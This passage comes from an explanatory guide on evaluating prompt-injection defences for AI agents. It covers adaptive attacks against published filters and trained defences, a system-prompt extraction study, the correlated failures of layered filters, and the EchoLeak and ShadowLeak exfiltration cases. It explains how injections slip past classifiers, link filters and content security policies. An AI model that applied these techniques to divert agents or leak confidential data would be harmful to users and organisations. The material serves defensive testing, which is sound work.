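An attacker who knows how a defence works can better choose what to change. Nasr and colleagues measured this with MELON, a defence that runs the model twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the retrieved material. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from the retrieved material rather than the user. An automated search with no information about this design succeeded in 76 per cent of cases with Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers gave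 the search full details of MELON, it soon found injections that had a different effect during the summarising run, and success rose to 95 per cent.

Effort matters because an attacker's first few attempts may all fail. Jannawar's master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), reports that when targets resisted a fixed library of 279 prompts, evolved versions of those prompts succeeded within three to five generations. A generation is one round of altering the more successful prompts and trying again.

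### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the largest demonstration of this problem in October 2025. They attacked 12 defences of four types:

- prompting defences, which reword or rearrange the model's input (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO)
- training defences, which retrain the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign)
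- filters, which classify text as safe or unsafe (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor)
- secret-knowledge defences, which rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about (Data Sentinel and MELON)

They also used four families of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to find which words to change. The researchers found these unreliable and used them only against RPO. Reinforcement learning attacks score each attempt by an attacking model and update that model's weights so that later attempts score higher. Search attacks keep a pool of past attempts and ask an LLM to write improved versions of them. For the fourth family, human attacks, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which they wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again.

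The attack success rate was above 90 per cent for most of the 12 defences, although most of the originally reported rates were near zero. The researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the automatic scoring. The search used disguises, encodings and changes of format or language already in the literature, fitted to each defence, and did not appear to need new ideas.

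The two simplest prompting defences show how large the gap between results against fixed and adaptive attacks can be. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's task from retrieved text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as booking travel or sending messages while some of the data it reads contains injections. The table compares one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks with the adaptive search on two of the four models tested, and also includes the filter PIGuard.

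| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

On the other two models, the search beat both prompting defences at least 99 per cent of the time. Contest participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. A common method was to present the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not stop this, because the attacker's task appears to be part of that request.

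The search could make up to 800 queries in each scenario and needed only one success, whereas the fixed attack used a single template. Some of the gap must therefore come from having more tries, but the table doesn't show how much comes from that and how much from learning between tries. The distinction may not matter much to a defender, because a real attacker would also make many tries and learn from them.

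Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. This looks slightly too strong, since their search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75 per cent of scenarios without a defence and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. But they ran the search only once per scenario, found that results varied a lot between runs, and expected a larger budget to raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

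The figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the goals, benchmarks and attack methods differed. The 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers is how often they obtained harmful content, while the 71 per cent against PIGuard is how often they got an agent to take an unauthorised action. A team choosing a filter would have to test the candidates on the same tasks, against the same attacker with the same budget.

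### A low score that belongs to the model

In the table, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Anyone who added a useless filter to that model and ran the fixed attack could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same thing with Claude Haiku 4.5. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against the undefended model, so there was almost nothing for any defence to improve. The removal test described in the previous section exposes this problem. If the attack set hardly ever succeeds with the defence switched off, its results can't show that the defence works.

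AutoDojo is a tool for generating adaptive injections against AI agents. An LLM examines a ranked list of earlier injections, suggests why each succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. The tool plants the new injection in data that the agent reads, tests it with several different user requests, and counts how many end with the agent doing what the attacker wanted. It stops after six rounds. The LLM has information about the general types of defence that exist, but not about which one is in use, and the only feedback it receives is the count of successes.

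Ma and colleagues used the tool on ten defences and five models. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones. Under adaptive attack, the share of attacks that got through rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent for a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent for Protect AI's filter. The increase was much smaller on some other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's rate rose only from zero to 4.6 per cent.

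Success also depended on how much the user left the agent to decide. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases where the user fully specified the task, and in 54.2 per cent of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second kind of task, an injection can look like another step to carry out, so a filter for suspicious instructions has little to detect. The shop's assistant is safer when a customer asks for a refund on a named order than when they ask it to follow the steps on the returns page. A test set that contains only fully specified requests will make the defence look better than it is.

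He and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. That gap is 20.1 percentage points, and the gap on a second model was 11.5, for an average of 15.8. However, they measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If they chose those cases because attacks tend to work on them, some of the rise would have appeared without any adaptation. The result is good evidence that defences that fixed attacks rarely beat, such as PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, can still fail against adaptive ones, but 15.8 points is a poor estimate of how much adaptation adds.

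### Where checks in program code held

Some defences in the AutoDojo study did much better than the filters by restricting what the agent may do, or by tracking where a value came from before letting the agent use it in an important action. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every kind of user task, under both fixed and adaptive attacks. Ma is also the lead author of ROPE, so an independent test of it would be welcome. A fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective defence overall. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL and similar designs out of the 12 defences they tested, because an agent that settles its plan before reading any outside data can't be diverted in most of the scenarios they used.

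This protection can reduce the share of ordinary tasks that a model completes. With DRIFT, the share for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered the share by at most seven percentage points.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler check in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a system prompt and had an LLM-driven attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages a round, altered the ones that worked best, and occasionally tried a new approach. It sent more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off, so that the results would reflect the added defences.

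After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly good. They had leaked fragments, but only the undefended system had given up its whole prompt. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds, stopping when a single response disclosed almost everything:

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input filter (text patterns plus an LLM classifier) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
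| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter in application code | Did not break |
| All of the above together | Did not break |

Scores stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped in a single round, so a team watching the trend would have had little warning. A team that stopped after 25 rounds would have recorded the last of the five defences to break as leaking in 0.4 per cent of attacks, with only trivial leaks. The exact order in which the defences broke deserves less weight, because the researchers describe repeat runs only for the two configurations that held.

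Both of those included the output filter, which blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the total for each configuration.) When they removed the output filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though the worst score was too low for a complete secret to have leaked.

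The result of zero recorded leaks does not establish that the secrets stayed secret, because the filter and the scoring program both look for exact pieces of the system prompt. If the attacker got the model to encode a secret or spell it out letter by letter, the filter would let it through and the scorer would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that an attacker can't use persuasion to stop ordinary code from applying its rule.

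This kind of protection suits the shop's refund limit better than it suits a hidden password. An attacker can't disguise a £10,000 refund by encoding it, because the payment system has to receive the actual sum. The closest equivalent to the spelling trick is to split a large refund into several smaller ones, and the developer's table of test cases had already exposed that gap.

### When the attack search finds nothing

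A defence may not be robust even if a team follows all of these studies' recommendations, runs an adaptive attack for a week and finds no way through. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports a result like this without concluding that the defence is robust.

RAISED, published in October 2026, is a method of training models to behave as if an injection were not there. On AgentDojo it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent. Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that uses reinforcement learning. PISmith learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, but for most combinations of model and defence every attempt scored exactly zero, so it could not improve. They write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they limit their claims to fixed attacks.

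A score that records only success or failure makes this problem more likely. To avoid it, Nasr and colleagues had a second LLM rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and comment on the response, so that the search could detect near misses. That rating can also mislead. In one of their reinforcement learning runs, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence.

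A search can also miss attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with the human contest on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 20 (69 per cent), while at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. Anyone who had relied on the search alone would have passed nine scenarios that people could break. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario while the search had one run. Among participants who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75 per cent.

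The choice of search method also affects the measured success rate. Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo and four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of runs against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent. AutoDojo succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time, and the best of the others 23.1 per cent. A team with only the older tools would have measured a success rate less than half as high, even though the agent had no defence.

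Before trusting a failed search, the shop's developer can quickly check it by running the same search with the defence switched off or deliberately weakened. If the search still fails, its failure against the full defence is very little evidence that the defence works. If it breaks the weakened version in 20 messages but fails against the full one after 2,000, that is evidence that the defence helps, but only against that search and within that budget.

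### Would a real attacker get this far?

Developers often object, reasonably, that nobody will attack a kettle shop with the resources of an AI laboratory. Nasr and colleagues largely concede the premise. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their search against the filters also received the detector's confidence score, which the shop's customers would never see.

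The successful attacks didn't take many attempts. Across the models and defences tested on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. A person could type 110 messages in an evening. The search's queries may have been more effective than those most people would write, but anyone can pay for access to a capable LLM and have it write them.

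AutoDojo's attacker is closer to one the shop might face. It needs only a place to post text and a way to notice success, such as money arriving in an account. Its success rates are mostly lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, as one would expect of a weaker attacker, but the studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the difference can't be attributed to access alone. AutoDojo does make attacks easier in one respect, because no one notices the failed attempts or removes the text.

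The contest gives some idea of how much harder a defence can make an attack. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4 per cent succeeded with MELON. At 0.4 per cent, an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 would be 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. MELON can therefore be broken, but it may still discourage an attacker who gives up after ten tries. With several other defences, the success rate was higher than with no defence. All these rates are rough because they depend on who took part and how hard they tried.

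The rest of the application affects whether 500 attempts are practical. A customer who sends 500 strange messages from one account is easy to spot, and the shop could lock the account after the first 20. The longest campaign that broke a defence in Deep and colleagues' study took up to 2,770 messages. But an attacker can get around a lock by opening more accounts or by practising elsewhere. Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector and test messages against it at home, so a shop that uses one of these unmodified may see only the final, successful version of the attack. An attack developed on a copy may not work on the shop's system, but the attacker loses little by trying.

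The value of a successful attack is also easy to underestimate. A single £100 refund would hardly justify a week's work, but a method that works once may work from other accounts, and the person who found it can post it online for others to use without skill or patience.

Testing whether a defence can be broken therefore calls for a different test from testing whether a likely attacker would break it. To test whether it can be broken, the developer should give the attacker every advantage, including the filter's code, its scores and as much time as the team can spare. One confirmed success shows that the defence can be broken, but a lack of success doesn't prove that it can't. A penetration test has the same limitation because its time is fixed.

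For the second, the developer has to describe the attacker before starting. At the shop, this might be a person who has three customer accounts, can't see the filter's scores, uses an LLM to help with rewording, and gives up after 200 messages. The developer should report these conditions along with the number of attempts before the first success. None of the studies above observed real attackers, so the description is partly a guess, and the developer should repeat the test assuming an attacker with more resources to see how much the result changes.

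If a determined attacker can get past the shop's input filter but the likely attacker usually can't, the filter is worth keeping because it reduces the number of attacks that reach the model. It would be a mistake to rely on the filter and raise the refund limit to £10,000, because the likely attacker would then be someone who doesn't give up after 200 messages.

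## What changes when separately tested defences are put together

Suppose the shop's manager hears that attackers can get past the input filter and proposes buying a second one from a supplier. In separate tests, the shop's filter and the supplier's filter each miss 5 per cent of attacks. (Version C was much worse, but 5 per cent keeps the arithmetic simple.) The manager multiplies the two rates and expects only 0.25 per cent of attacks to pass both filters.

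### The arithmetic of two filters

The manager's multiplication is right only if the filters fail independently, meaning that an attack that passes one is no more likely than any other to pass the other. The general rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A means that an attack passes the shop's filter, and B means that it passes the supplier's. P(B given A) is the share of attacks passing the shop's filter that also pass the supplier's. If that share is 60 per cent, then 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, so 3 per cent of attacks pass both filters, twelve times as many as the manager expected. The supplier's filter still cuts the miss rate from 5 to 3 per cent, but the manager expected a twentyfold cut.

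Neither filter's own test results include the 60 per cent figure. Two filters that each miss 5 per cent of attacks could together miss between none and 5 per cent, depending on how much their misses overlap. To measure the overlap, the developer has to send the same attacks to both. Version C missed 15 of its 60 held-out attacks, so the developer could quickly check by sending those 15 to the supplier's filter and counting how many get through. With so few messages, the result will be rough.

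Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relationship using the correlation ρ between the two filters' failures:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ√[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

When ρ is zero, this reduces to the manager's multiplication. In the 3 per cent example, ρ is about 0.58. Much weaker correlations also matter when miss rates are low. With ρ at 0.1, about 0.7 per cent of attacks would pass both filters, nearly three times the manager's figure.

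Overlap has the opposite effect on false refusals. An honest customer's message has to pass both filters, so the shop turns away fewer customers when both filters refuse the same ones. Version C refused seven of 200 customers. If the supplier's filter refuses seven others, the shop turns away 14, or 7 per cent. If it refuses the same seven, the total stays at seven.

### How often real defences fail together

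Designers often multiply the miss rates of separate defences without measuring how often those defences miss the same attacks. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, multiplies estimated bypass rates for four layers. It then recalculates on the assumption that the layers' failures are strongly correlated, and estimates that about 8 per cent of attacks would get through.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between defences that approve or block actions proposed by AI agents. The test included 560 actions that a defence should block, such as exposing a password or destroying data. One defence was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were LLMs acting as judges.

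| Pair of defences | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of these judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The misses of a DeepSeek judge overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as misses overlapped among judges from a single developer.

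Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent defences that would achieve it. For the shop's two filters, solving 0.05ⁿ = 0.03 gives n ≈ 1.17, so the shop would run two filters and get the protection of slightly more than one. Yang's pairs of judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 independent defences, while the text patterns plus a judge were equivalent to about 1.8 to 2.1.

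These figures make the case for pairing an LLM with text patterns look stronger than it is. Yang also developed the patterns and had tuned them on some of the test cases. The patterns missed 52.9 per cent of cases in a set about cloud services, which they did not target. Every defence missed most of the cases in another team's collection, and the overlap between patterns and judges there was about midway between independence and complete overlap. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the defences, and Yang does not claim to have proved independence. Still, the contrast with the pairs of judges reappeared when Yang repeated the measurements with other model versions.

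Yang found that adding patterns for cloud services cut the pattern set's miss rate by a fifth. But every group of three judges was already catching the actions that the new patterns stopped, so combining the new patterns with the judges stopped nothing more. A developer can therefore improve a filter's own score without making the whole application any safer.

The results also depend on what counts as a miss. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if a referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8 per cent if it doesn't. The same question applies to the shop's refunds above £100, which go to staff, because a referral protects the shop only if somebody examines it properly before paying.

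### Why filters miss the same attacks

Filters often fail together because developers build them from similar models and data. If the shop and its supplier both retrain small LLMs on the same public attack collections, both filters may miss an attack unlike anything in those collections. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so upgrading both filters could make their remaining errors more alike.

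Models from different developers can make similar errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons. Forecasting is very different from detecting attacks, so the shop can't use these correlations in the formula above.

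Even filters that share no data or design can miss the same attacks, because some attacks are hard for any filter to recognise. Suppose 90 per cent of attacks are easy to spot and each filter misses 1 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are hard and each filter misses 41 per cent of them. Each filter's overall miss rate is then 5 per cent. If the filters fail independently within each group, the share of attacks that pass both is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7 per cent, which is nearly seven times the manager's figure.

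It is difficult to say how much of the overlap in real defences comes from this. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted referrals. The shop doesn't need the answer to measure its current risk, because a count of attacks that pass both filters includes every cause. The answer would matter more when choosing a replacement, since a filter built from different data won't help much if the remaining attacks are simply hard.

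### Attacking the assembled defences

A count of shared misses on a fixed list doesn't account for adaptive attackers, who can look for messages that pass all the defences at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on an older open-weight model, Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests. When they attacked six defences separately, writing new messages for each, 47 per cent of attempts were for requests that had got past every defence. When they attacked all six together, 57 per cent of attempts succeeded. The strongest single defence had let through 65 per cent, so combining the six lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points, not the 17 expected from the separate tests. They also attacked four pairs of defences, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

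That comparison left out a seventh defence, a trained classifier, because it blocked almost everything and would have hidden the effects of the others. By itself, the classifier let through only 3 per cent of attacks, but it let through 19 per cent of a different kind, so its usefulness depended heavily on the type of attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent 100 harmless requests to all seven defences together. The separate tests had predicted 60 refusals, but the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no defence had refused when tested alone. Some of the defences alter the model's instructions or the user's text, which changes what the rest of the system processes. The harmless requests were meant to resemble harmful ones, so a kettle shop should see far fewer refusals, but adding up the separate refusal rates could still give it a wrong estimate.

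### Failures between modules

Sometimes every module passes its own tests and the fault is in how programmers connected them. For example, the input filter may work on everything it receives, while some text reaches the model by a different route. Suppose the shop lets customers upload photos of damaged goods, and a program extracts any writing in the photo and adds it to the model's input after the filter has run. An attacker can then put an instruction in a photo, and the filter won't check it. OWASP recommends looking for such gaps by planting a test instruction in a document and importing the document through the application's normal process. The tester should first confirm that retrieval returns the document, then test whether the model follows the instruction. Otherwise, a harmless reply might only mean that the instruction never reached the model.

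The application may also change text after a filter has approved it. The shop might run its filter on foreign-language messages, which the filter handles badly, and then translate them into English for the model. Or it might check each message separately and then join the last ten, so that an instruction spread over three harmless-looking messages becomes complete only after the checks. The developer can log the exact text each module receives and compare it with the text the model gets.

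An indirect injection can also arrive through a trusted tool. The order database belongs to the shop, but customers write the delivery notes stored in it. Suppose staff who review refunds above £100 use another assistant to summarise each order. An attacker could write a delivery note that makes the summary falsely state that the goods have come back. An employee following the procedure might then approve the refund, even though the database returned the correct record.

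Permissions can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the shop adds a delivery-tracking tool that logs in with its own account, which can read every customer's address. The tracking service correctly accepts requests from that account, and the chat correctly admits only logged-in customers. But a customer who persuades the model to look up someone else's parcel can get an address they could not have requested directly. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The shop can fix this by passing the customer's identity with each request, so that the tracking service applies the customer's permissions instead of the tool's.

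Finally, text that was harmless in the output filter can become active when another program displays it. The chat page may load images automatically or turn part of a reply into a link, and a spreadsheet may treat an exported reply as a formula. Testing the filter with plain text won't reveal this, so the developer has to know which notations the page or spreadsheet accepts and test the filter together with that program.

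### When a bypass does no harm

Combining modules can also protect an application when one of them fails. Suppose a tester uses 200 attacks to try to get the shop's assistant to refund other customers' orders. Fifty pass the input filter, and in 12 of those cases the model writes the forbidden tool call. The permission check blocks all 12, so the shop issues no refunds.

The filter's bypass rate is 25 per cent, the model's failure rate across all attempts is 6 per cent, and the rate of unauthorised refunds is zero. Reporting only the 25 per cent makes the refund system look much weaker than it is, while reporting only the zero hides how much the system depends on the permission check. If a programmer later lets the assistant issue gift vouchers and forgets to add the same check, similar attacks could start costing the shop money.

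Whether a bypass can do harm also depends on the goal of the attack. The permission check stops the payment, but it doesn't stop the assistant from telling the customer that the refund is on its way. OWASP therefore recommends judging how severe the harm is separately from whether the attack technically succeeded. Teams may also consider whether the attack raised an alert and how quickly someone could respond.

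### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee an email. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak. Microsoft deployed a fix in May and published an advisory on 11 June, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

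The short advisory, reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The advisory's questions and answers, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), add that Microsoft had fully mitigated the problem, users did not need to do anything, and nobody had exploited it.

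*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the attack in detail, based on public information rather than a reproduction of the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the attacker's instructions and puts confidential information into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically requests that address, which sends the information to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

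Three defences stood in the way:

| Defence | How the attack got past it | Module test that could have found the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email resembled an ordinary business request to a human reader | New injections written in everyday office language, tested alongside real office emails |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It missed an alternative link notation that the display accepted | Every link and image notation that the display accepts |
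| A content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load material from | A Microsoft Teams service on an approved site would fetch outside addresses on request | A check of each approved site for services that fetch any address they receive |

Once the researchers had beaten the classifier and the link filter, they could leak data if the employee clicked a link. To remove the need for a click, they tried an image, which the program would load automatically. The content security policy blocked the image because the attacker's site was not on the approved list. The automatic leak worked only when the researchers sent the request through the Teams service.

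The link filter was probably the easiest of the three to test properly, because a display program accepts a limited number of notations and a developer can try them all. Fixing it would have broken the chain that Reddy and Gujral describe, since both the link and the image used the alternative notation. Tests of the classifier could only have sampled possible wordings. The content security policy would have passed a simple test that it blocks unapproved sites, so the tester would also have had to ask what an attacker could do with the approved ones.

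Copilot also combined an outsider's email with confidential documents, which tests of the individual modules would probably have missed. The employee was entitled to read both, so the access controls worked as intended. A test of the whole product could have exposed the problem. The tester would put a canary phrase in an internal document, send an email containing test instructions from an outside account, ask Copilot an ordinary question, and search all outgoing requests for the phrase.

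Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents and restricting where the application can send requests. They also rate eight defences against the steps of the attack in a table. Although they refer to "our tests" when explaining the ratings, they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements.

Multiplying the three defences' miss rates would not have predicted EchoLeak, because the researchers worked on one obstacle at a time and kept each solution when they moved to the next, rather than sending random emails until one passed everything.

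A similar vulnerability in OpenAI's ChatGPT shows why the location of a defence matters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the ShadowLeak attack used an email with hidden instructions to make the Deep Research tool search a user's Gmail inbox and send data to an outside website. The outgoing request came from the research service instead of the user's browser, so someone monitoring only the user's computer could have missed the leak. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August 2025.

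## Preparing the system and agreeing the scope of a penetration test

The researchers who found EchoLeak attacked Copilot as a finished product, where they had to get past one defence after another. A formal penetration test lets a separate team do the same to the shop's assistant, but only for a fixed time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop hires two testers for ten working days at £1,000 each per day, a total of £20,000. If they spend the first three days waiting for passwords and finding a fault that the developers already know about, the shop has wasted £6,000 and has seven days of testing left.

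### When the system is ready

The right time for a penetration test depends partly on what the shop wants to learn. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a general manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that an organisation that suspects weaknesses may test early to confirm them, or repair them first and then test whether the repairs work. For a system that nobody has ever tested, *Planning for Information Security Testing*, an article from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, recommends starting with a vulnerability assessment, which looks for weaknesses without a full-scale attack. The organisation uses the results to harden the system before a penetration test.

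The shop's developers have already done much of this work through build-time testing, but before the testers arrive, they should repair the serious failures they found. For example, they should settle whether the £100 limit covers each request or the whole order. Otherwise the testers would probably find the gap quickly, and the shop would be paying them to report a problem it already knew about. If a repair has to wait, the developers can list the failure for the testers, who can use it as a step in a longer attack.

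The build also has to be stable. NIST advises against testing during upgrades or other changes to a system's security, so if the shop plans to replace its model next month, it should usually test after the change.

The developer can easily forget to check that the logs work before the test. One way to check is to send a message through the chat and follow it in the logs from the filter's score to the retrieved records, the tool call, the permission decision and the payment. If any of these steps is missing, a tester whose attack fails may not know which defence stopped it, or whether it reached the application at all.

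Someone who can fix the assistant should be available during the test and for a few weeks afterwards. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that schedules for red teaming, meaning tests of an AI system from an attacker's point of view, leave enough time for repairs. If the shop tests a new version the week before launch, it may have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a known fault. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, lists keeping the option to cancel a release if testing finds too many vulnerabilities as a good practice.

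### Freezing and recording the version

OWASP advises testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. The shop should also freeze that version for the whole test, so that results from the first day and the last describe the same assistant. A record for the shop might contain:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version and settings of the main model and of any model that acts as a filter |
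| Prompts | The system prompt, and the template that combines it with messages and retrieved text |
| Filters | The version, the threshold, and which text each filter screens |
| Tools | What each tool can do, which account it logs in with, and what that account may read or change |
| Data sources | A dated copy of the help pages and comments, and the retrieval settings |
| Other software | The versions of plug-ins and libraries |
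| Limits | Messages allowed per minute, refund limits, and the rule for locking accounts |
| Memory and training | Whether the assistant keeps conversations or learns from them |

The Japan AI Safety Institute asks testers to collect most of this information. The last row matters because, as the institute explains, attack messages may degrade a system that learns from what users type. The shop should therefore agree beforehand how to restore the assistant to its earlier state.

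The shop can freeze its own code, but it may not control a model that another company runs. If the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the shop should use that rather than a name that always points to the newest one. The developer can also run the same 50 stored messages every morning. If the assistant refuses about 12 of them each day and then refuses 30, something has probably changed, and the testers should keep the results from before and after the jump separate.

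NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten a system's settings for a test and relax them afterwards. The shop's manager can use a dated record of the settings to compare the tested assistant with the one customers are using a week later.

Developers may also want to repair a fault as soon as the testers report it. If the fault puts customers at risk, the developers should repair the live assistant at once and leave the frozen copy unchanged. If the testers are working on the live assistant, the developers should record the time of the repair, because an attack that worked before the repair may fail after it.

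### How far the test environment may differ

A test on the live assistant examines the system customers use, but it may slow their chats, expose their data or trigger real payments. NIST suggests using a separate system for attacks likely to interrupt a service, and replacing personal data with invented data if testers might otherwise see records they aren't authorised to see. It adds that test and production systems are rarely identical, so a test on a copy can miss vulnerabilities.

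GovRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services that US state and local governments use, gives more weight to realism in its *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2026). It expects a provider's production system to be robust enough to withstand a penetration test, because a development environment may not accurately represent the production system.

For the shop, it is better to do most of the testing on a copy, because the most important attacks involve trying to take money and other people's records. The copy can contain invented customers, run on fewer servers and use the payment company's test mode, in which no money moves. But its prompts, filters, permissions, tool accounts and the program that displays replies should match the live assistant's. Testers using a copy of Copilot that allowed images only from its own server would have missed the last step of EchoLeak, which depended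 on the list of approved sites.

The amount of data can also affect the results. If the copy has 12 help pages and the live site has 2,000, retrieval will pick up a planted comment far more often in the copy. The shop should therefore load the full set of help pages into the copy, since they contain nothing private. On the last day, the testers can repeat a few successful attacks on the live assistant, using only their own accounts and orders, to check that the results hold there too.

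### What the builders hand over

The developers know a lot that would take the testers days to work out. They can hand over:

- a threat model, which describes who might attack the assistant, what they would want and where they could get in
- a diagram of every module and the text or data that passes between them
- the regression tests, with their latest results
- known bypasses, including failures that the shop has chosen to accept
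- reports from any earlier tests

The diagram may save the most time. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends starting with system and network diagrams and tracing how the model's inputs and outputs connect to the rest of the system. An attacker who controls the model's output may be able to use it to attack those other parts. At the shop, the diagram would show that the refund tool, the delivery-tracking tool and the chat page all act on text from the model. If this cuts the time the testers need to understand the assistant from two days to half a day, the shop gains three tester-days.

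Testers risk adopting the developers' assumptions. If the diagram leaves out photo uploads because another team added them later, testers who work from it may test every route it shows thoroughly and never try hiding an instruction in a photo. A long list of known bypasses can have a similar effect, because testers may be tempted to spend the week on variations of attacks that have already worked.

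The shop can reduce this risk without keeping everything secret. On the first morning, the testers can explore the assistant as customers and write down their own ideas for attacks before they read the threat model or the list of bypasses. When they then compare their ideas with those documents, any that the developers missed are a good place to start. The documents may also save them a day's searching by listing attacks they hadn't thought of. The shop can also reserve two of the ten days for attacks unrelated to anything in the handover.

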